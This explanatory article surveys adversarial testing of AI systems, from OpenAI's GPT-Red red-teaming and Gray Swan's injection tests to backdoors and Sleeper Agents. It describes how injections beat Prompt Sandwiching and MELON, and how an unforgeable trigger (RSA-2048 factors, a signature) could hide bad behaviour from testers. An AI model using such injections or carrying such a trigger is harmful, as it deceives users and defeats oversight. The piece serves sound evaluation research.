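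OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks in other ways. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 graphics processor to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. This search tested GPT-5.6 together with its safeguards, including classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

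OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and does not plan to, because criminals could use it to carry out attacks. Nikhil Kandpal, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that attacks can do more damage as models act more on their own (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Unlike KataGo, GPT-Red isn't available to outside researchers, so they can't check its success rates and must supply their own attacks to compare OpenAI's models with those of other companies.

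### GPT-6 Astra and an outside test

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct ones. OpenAI considers the direct test saturated, meaning it can no longer show much difference between models.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI partly separated training from testing. It assembled a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of them came from an adversary that had not written any of Astra's training data. Astra refused most of the requests in the set. It also did better than earlier models against adversaries that adapt over several turns. OpenAI had kept these adversaries out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with. These tests are harder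 to pass by learning one adversary's habits, although OpenAI still chose all the adversaries.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran an outside evaluation in collaboration with OpenAI. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026. Each attack hides instructions in material that an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer. Gray Swan estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra.

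The outside test confirms that Astra is more resistant, but shows a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own test. In OpenAI's test, with GPT-Red as the adversary, failures per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. In Gray Swan's test, the chance of a successful attack fell by a factor of about three. The tests' different counting methods explain little of this gap. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a factor of about 3.5.

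One possible reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and its successors, so the models improve most against that kind of attack. Another is that Gray Swan had selected its attacks, so its collection may contain more of the few that still work. The Astra version in this test had its safeguards on, which if anything should have made its improvement look larger. OpenAI could learn more by having Gray Swan's competitors attack Astra directly, since their saved attacks were months old when Astra came out.

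## What a found failure shows and what an empty search leaves open

One lost game proves that a Go program can lose, but a thousand wins don't prove that it can't, because the next opponent may try something new. The same is true of tests of aircraft software and language models. One valid failure proves that a weakness exists, but an empty search shows only that this adversary, with this budget and threat model, didn't find one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most a test can do for a defence is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

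An empty search is evidence that the target lacks a weakness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the adversary was to find the weakness if it existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a target has a certain kind of weakness. If the adversary would find such a weakness 90% of the time, an empty search lowers that probability to about 9%. If the adversary would find it only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the probability only to about 44%.

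Developers rarely know how likely an adversary is to find a fault that exists. They can estimate this by trying the adversary on targets with known faults, but the estimate may not carry over to other targets. One poker adversary, for example, did well in small games but missed much of Slumbot's weakness.

### Checking a reported failure

A reported failure may be invalid because the adversary broke the rules, the grader misjudged the result, or the situation could never arise. Go players objected that the pass-adversary's wins broke the rules, since people score the game differently. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks on language models by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

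Checking replies by hand becomes impractical when a test involves hundreds of thousands of attempts. Franco (2026) used a panel of models instead in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The study tried automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A fast grader scored the replies during each attack. Five models from five companies then judged every reply the grader flagged, and Franco counted a success only if at least four classified the reply as harmful.

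The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes flagged by the fast grader, depending on the attack and the target. The lowest share was for PAIR, which keeps rewriting one prompt, against Opus 4.8. Working back from the confirmed successes, we can estimate that the success rate under the fast grader alone would have been about 49% of attempts for PAIR and about 16% for TAP, which searches a tree of candidate prompts. After the panel's review, the rates were 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for TAP. A tester who trusted the fast grader would have greatly overstated the danger and picked the wrong attack as the strongest.

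The judges' verdicts also differed. Of the same 6,840 attempts, GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20.0%, and the other three judges labeled between 58% and 66%. Because Gemini labeled so few attempts harmful, most successes needed the agreement of all four other judges. A panel reduces the influence of one unusual judge, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong.

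When real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate grader flags mostly false ones. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and the grader flags all of these but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 100 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so only about 17% of the flags are correct. An adversary trained on the grader's scores can lower that share further by learning to produce false successes.

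Grader errors can also hide failures. PAIR stops as soon as the fast grader flags a success, so a false positive ends an attack that might have worked a few steps later. Franco's panel also saw only flagged replies, so it could not recover harmful ones that the fast grader had missed. The panel's 7.7% for PAIR may therefore be too low.

A failure can be real and correctly graded but still show little about ordinary use. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. On average, changing about five of the 37,632 numbers in an image changed the network's answer. In one image, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. This proves that the network is fragile, but not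 that a car would drive through a red light, because a car would normally use other sensors as well and an attacker would need some way to change that pixel.

Lan's edited Go positions and errors in aircraft simulators raise the same doubt. Uesato and colleagues avoided it by letting their adversary choose only starting conditions that the environment could produce.

### From success rates to failure rates

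An adversary's success rate differs from the target's failure rate in use, because the adversary chooses the tests. Suppose 1% of a car's runs in normal use are in difficult conditions, and the car crashes in 10% of those runs and never otherwise. Its crash rate in use is 0.1%. If an adversary picks difficult conditions for half of its tests, the car crashes in 5% of all the tests.

A tester can correct for this by giving less weight to conditions that the adversary chose too often. In the example, difficult conditions make up 50% of the tests and 1% of ordinary driving, so each crash should count as 1/50 of a crash. A thousand tests produce about 50 crashes, which count as one, so the estimated crash rate is 0.1%. A thousand ordinary runs would also produce one crash on average, but more than a third of the time they would produce none.

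This technique is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use, q(x) the probability that the tester chooses it, and C equal to 1 if the target fails and 0 otherwise. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ C · p(x) / q(x)

If f(x) is the target's chance of failing from x, the average of this estimate is

Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x)

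The right-hand side is the true failure rate. The choice of q cancels out, as long as the tester sometimes chooses every condition from which the target can fail. A good choice of q makes the estimate more precise, and Uesato and colleagues show that the best one is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If two conditions are equally common and the target fails in 9% of runs from the first and 1% from the second, the tester should choose the first condition three times as often as the second, because three is the square root of the ratio between the failure rates.

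Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so the researchers used their network that predicts falls from the records of earlier, weaker agents. The procedure for the simulated humanoids is as follows:

1. Draw a starting pose at random, as in ordinary use.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), using the network's prediction for f(x). Otherwise, draw another.
3. Run the agent from the pose. If it falls, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
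4. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large sample of ordinary poses.

Drawing and discarding poses takes almost no computation compared with running the agent. With this method, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs, while random testing needed 510,000. On the simulated driving task, the method needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. The researchers could check these estimates because they had also measured the true rates, using 20 million ordinary runs for the humanoid and five million for the car.

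Measuring a failure rate is much harder than finding a failure. With the same predictor, the tester had found a fall in a median of 33 runs, because finding one required locating only one kind of dangerous pose. To measure the rate, the tester has to sample all the kinds that matter.

If the predictor overlooks one kind of failure, the estimate usually comes out too low. Suppose that 0.1% of poses belong to an unusual group from which the agent falls 10% of the time. This group adds one fall per 10,000 runs to the true rate. But the predictor rates these poses as so safe that the tester uses one only once in 100,000 runs. A test of 15,000 runs then has about a 1.5% chance of including a fall from this group. If it does, that fall counts as 100 falls and the estimate is far too high. Otherwise, the estimate leaves the group out. The method is still correct on average over many tests, but a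 developer who runs the test once can't rely on that average.

Uesato and colleagues give some reasons to expect smaller errors in practice. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger, and theirs also rated unfamiliar poses as more dangerous. A tester can run ordinary random tests alongside the adversary, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and use the random tests' result if they find several failures.

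The method also helps developers choose between versions of a system. When the researchers compared 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never fell under random testing, which left no basis for choosing among them. The agent chosen using the weighted method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

All this requires knowing p(x), the distribution of conditions in ordinary use. Engineers can estimate the distribution of winds or track shapes from records. But attackers don't draw their prompts from a fixed distribution, and they change methods when one stops working. For prompt injections there may be no single failure rate to estimate, which is one reason GPT-5.6's scores differed so much from test to test.

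### Attacks that need the right settings

Reusing old failures as tests takes little computation, but it can find nothing even when the system still fails in other situations. Uesato and colleagues also restarted each humanoid from the poses that had made it fall during training, which usually found a fall faster than random testing did. But one of the five agents no longer fell from any of those poses, although it still fell from others.

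Language models provide a similar case. Franco tried fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, which succeeded in only 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. TAP, which adapts to the target's replies, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

Even an adversary that learns can fail because of how the tester trained it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tests simulated robots against adversaries that can slightly alter the robots' sensor readings. One attack, PA-AD, learns which action would harm the robot most and then alters the readings to push the robot towards it. The researchers trained this attack with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and picked out the strongest 5% for each defence, about 22 combinations.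 The strongest combinations overlapped little from one defence to another. A tester who tuned the attack on one defence and reused those settings on another could easily mistake a badly tuned attack for a strong defence.

A random search that tries only a few combinations of settings can miss the strong ones. If 5% of the combinations are strong, seven chosen at random have about a 30% chance of including at least one strong one, and 56 have about a 94% chance. Andam and colleagues tried random searches of between 7 and 56 combinations with another attack. The larger searches came closer to the strongest results from the full grid, but none found anything stronger.

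The main comparison used 1,296 adversaries made by training each PA-AD combination three times, plus 1,032 from two other attacks. Earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200 adversaries. Testing the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours for each type of robot.

The table shows how two defences for a walking robot performed against the strongest adversary of each type. A higher score means the robot walked better. Advis is the researchers' own method.

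| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,736 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would have concluded that PA-ATLA was more than twice as robust as Advis, but against Robust SARSA, Advis scored about twice as high as PA-ATLA. Advis also had the better worst-case score (2,155, compared with 1,624 for PA-ATLA), but this is weak evidence because most of these scores varied by more than 1,000 points. The evidence for the large drops under particular attacks is stronger.

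Averaging over adversaries can hide such drops. In another comparison, the agent with the best average failed completely against some adversaries, while a lower-ranked agent never did. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score, or the average over the worst few percent of adversaries, which suits tests against deliberate attackers.

### Defences that looked strong

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack suited to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases for most of the defences.

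Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Prewritten injections succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, but a search that revised its injections succeeded in more than 95% against either defence. One successful injection against Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the harmful action appeared to be part of fulfilling it.

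MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the material from the tools. If the model tries to take the same action in both runs, the action probably came from an injection, so MELON blocks it. Without a description of MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases. When the researchers gave it one, it wrote injections that told the model to ignore the harmful instruction if it was only summarising. The two runs then differed, and the success rate rose to 95%.

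The threat model therefore matters as much as the budget. The 76% applies to an attacker who doesn't know how the defence works. The 95% applies to one who has read the paper, which is the kind of attacker that developers of a public defence should plan for.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, without tightly limiting computing power. Their results therefore don't show how much harder each defence makes an attack. They acknowledge that a detector is still useful if it stops careless attackers. The detector PIGuard held up somewhat better than the rest, with 71% of attacks succeeding.

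Human attackers found weaknesses that the automated search missed. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one participant succeeded in each scenario of a selected subset, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Automated attackers have since improved, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than human testers did in OpenAI's comparison. But when a program's search finds nothing, a person with a different idea may still succeed.

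Several of the broken defences had been trained on fixed collections of attacks. Work on image classifiers had already shown that this gives little protection, and that generating new attacks during training works better, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. That favours co-training, but co-training doesn't guarantee protection. Data Sentinel, a detector trained against adapting attacks, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.

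### Searching for many kinds of failure

Coverage is how fully a search has tried the different kinds of situation in which a target might fail. Mode collapse reduces coverage, so a search can find thousands of failures that all have the same cause.

One remedy is to keep the worst failure found in each kind of situation. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, with a method called MADRID. They tested TiZero, a program that had learned simulated football partly through self-play, in 45 days of training on many computers. MADRID searches for starting positions of the players and the ball from which TiZero plays badly; it doesn't train an opponent.

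To tell a mistake from a hopeless position, MADRID uses reference players: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple scripted programs. Let V(A, B) be the average result for team A against team B from a given position, where a goal counts as 1 for the side that scores and −1 for the other. With T for TiZero and R for a reference player, the score of the position is

V(R, T) − V(T, T)

The score is high if the reference player does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself. A high score shows that better play was possible. A perfect player might do even better, so the score is a lower bound on how much an opponent could gain from TiZero's mistakes.

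The search keeps an archive with 160 cells for the ball's location and a separate copy of these for each of the 51 reference players, which makes 8,160 places in all. It works as follows:

1. Put some random positions in the archive with their scores.
2. Pick a stored position and shift the players and the ball slightly.
3. Play short games from the new position, four with the reference player and four with TiZero in its place, and calculate the score.
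4. Store the new position if its cell is empty or holds a lower score. Return to step 2.

On random positions, TiZero was slightly better on average than the reference players, so random testing would have suggested no weakness. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID kept, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. The failures had different causes. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when it could have moved closer to the middle, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted, and an opponent who ran slowly with the ball could get past three of them.

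Some of the stored scores are probably too high, because the archive keeps the highest of many noisy results. A team that scores from a position a quarter of the time has a 0.4% chance of scoring in four straight games, so about four in 1,000 such positions would look like certain goals. Testers can correct this by playing more games from the positions they keep. They also need to check whether the positions could occur in a match, since MADRID can place the players almost anywhere.

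A full archive shows coverage only of the features the tester chose. MADRID sorts positions by where the ball is, which pushes the search to cover the whole field but not every arrangement of defenders. Each cell also keeps only one position per reference player, so if TiZero makes two different mistakes with the ball in the same place, the archive may lose one of them.

The idea also works for text. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a related method called Rainbow Teaming, which evolves a varied collection of adversarial prompts. Meta used this method to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

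### Bounds from both sides

To show that no failure exists, a tester must assume something about the situations the search didn't try. Wu and colleagues make such an assumption for image classifiers. They want to find an image's maximum safe radius, the distance from that image to the nearest altered version that the network misclassifies. They measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

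Search can only give an upper limit on the safe radius. Wu and colleagues treat the search as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other changes pixels in it. To estimate the safe radius, the two players cooperate, and Monte Carlo tree search looks for a sequence of changes that makes the network misclassify the image. If it finds a misclassified image at distance 3, the safe radius is at most 3. Further search can lower this limit, but it can't show that every closer image is safe.

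The other limit comes from smoothness. Suppose that the network's confidence in the correct class can fall by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and its confidence in a rival class can rise by at most L₂. These rates are called Lipschitz constants. If the correct class leads by a margin g, the rival can't overtake it within a distance of

g / (L₁ + L₂)

With a lead of 0.6 and constants of 2 and 1, every image within a distance of 0.2 is safe from that rival, tested or not. The method checks a fine grid of altered images to extend the safe region. If the network classifies a grid point correctly by a wide enough margin, the images around it are safe too. A different algorithm, A* search, works outwards through the grid and raises the lower limit as it completes each level.

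For one handwritten digit, the tree search found a misclassified image at a distance of 2.84, and the smoothness argument guaranteed safety up to 0.012. The first distance is about the same as switching eight pixels from black to white, and the second is a change of about 1% in a single pixel. The distance to the nearest misclassified image could be anywhere between them, and a tester who had only the search result would not know how wide this range is.

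The two limits would eventually meet, but the computation grows very quickly with the size of the image. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes to more and more of the digit but kept the number of steps the same, the gap between the limits widened. The guarantee also depends on the constants, because the lower limit is wrong if the network's output can change faster than they allow. Setting the constants too high is safe but shortens the guaranteed distance.

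A useful guarantee of this kind seems hard to get for Go or for language models, because nearby inputs can lead to very different results. One stone can decide whether a large group lives, and one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

### Triggers that no search can produce

A larger budget helps with most of the problems above. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example in which it would not. Suppose that developers train a model together with an adversary that looks for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and that they penalise the model for each one. If the adversary found every such input, the finished model would always behave acceptably. The argument that it may not find them runs as follows:

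1. The model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge.
2. The model can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the two factors.
3. The adversary has to produce the factors to trigger the bad behaviour, and no published method can find them in a practical amount of time.
4. The adversary therefore never triggers it, and training never penalises it.
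5. If someone later finds the factors and gives them to the model, it behaves badly.

The example relies on an answer being easier to recognise than to produce. Its failure differs from the rare failures Uesato and colleagues studied because the adversary has no weaker version of it to learn from. A text with almost the right factors has no more effect than any other text.

Christiano called the example silly, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would create such a trigger. But someone who tampers with a model would have a reason to add one. They could make the bad behaviour depend on a digital signature that only they can produce, which would hide it from testers and keep other people from triggering it.

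Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes a simpler kind of hidden behaviour. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, and the hidden behaviour survived. *Sleeper Agents* reports that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

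Relying on an empty search can be a serious mistake after adversarial training. Before the training, a prompt that only resembles the trigger for a bad behaviour might set it off and reveal it. Afterwards, the model may respond only to the exact trigger, so the adversary finds fewer failures even though the model is just as dangerous when that trigger appears.

Anyone can type "2024", so the year trigger is not infeasible in Christiano's sense, and a tester who suspected it could find it in minutes. The experiment shows that a search can miss even an easy trigger if nobody thinks to try it, and that training against the failures found so far may leave that trigger in place. *Sleeper Agents* can't show how common such triggers are, because the researchers planted them. A later review of the evidence, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), draws the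 similarly limited conclusion that developers can't depend on further training to remove a hidden policy of this kind once a model has learned it.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes one way to deal with triggers that an adversary can't feasibly produce. In its account, ordinary training at best makes a model behave acceptably on average, and only if the inputs in use resemble those in training. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can describe a kind of input without producing an example. For the RSA model, it could propose "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer would then judge from the model's internal workings how the model would respond to such a text, and penalise it for an unacceptable response.

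The reasoning is that a rule for causing harm is a fault even if nobody can trigger it today. This shifts the difficulty to the overseer, who has to find that rule among billions of weights or at least recognise its effects. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on the problem, accepts the reasoning but warns that this approach may fail too. The notes suggest a fallback detector that would watch the model in use and stop it when it starts to act abnormally.

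Nobody would need to know the trigger in advance to use such a detector, but it would have to act before the harm was done and raise few false alarms. It would also need its own adversarial testing. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested looked for injected text, which is a different task, and attacks got past each one in at least 71% of cases.
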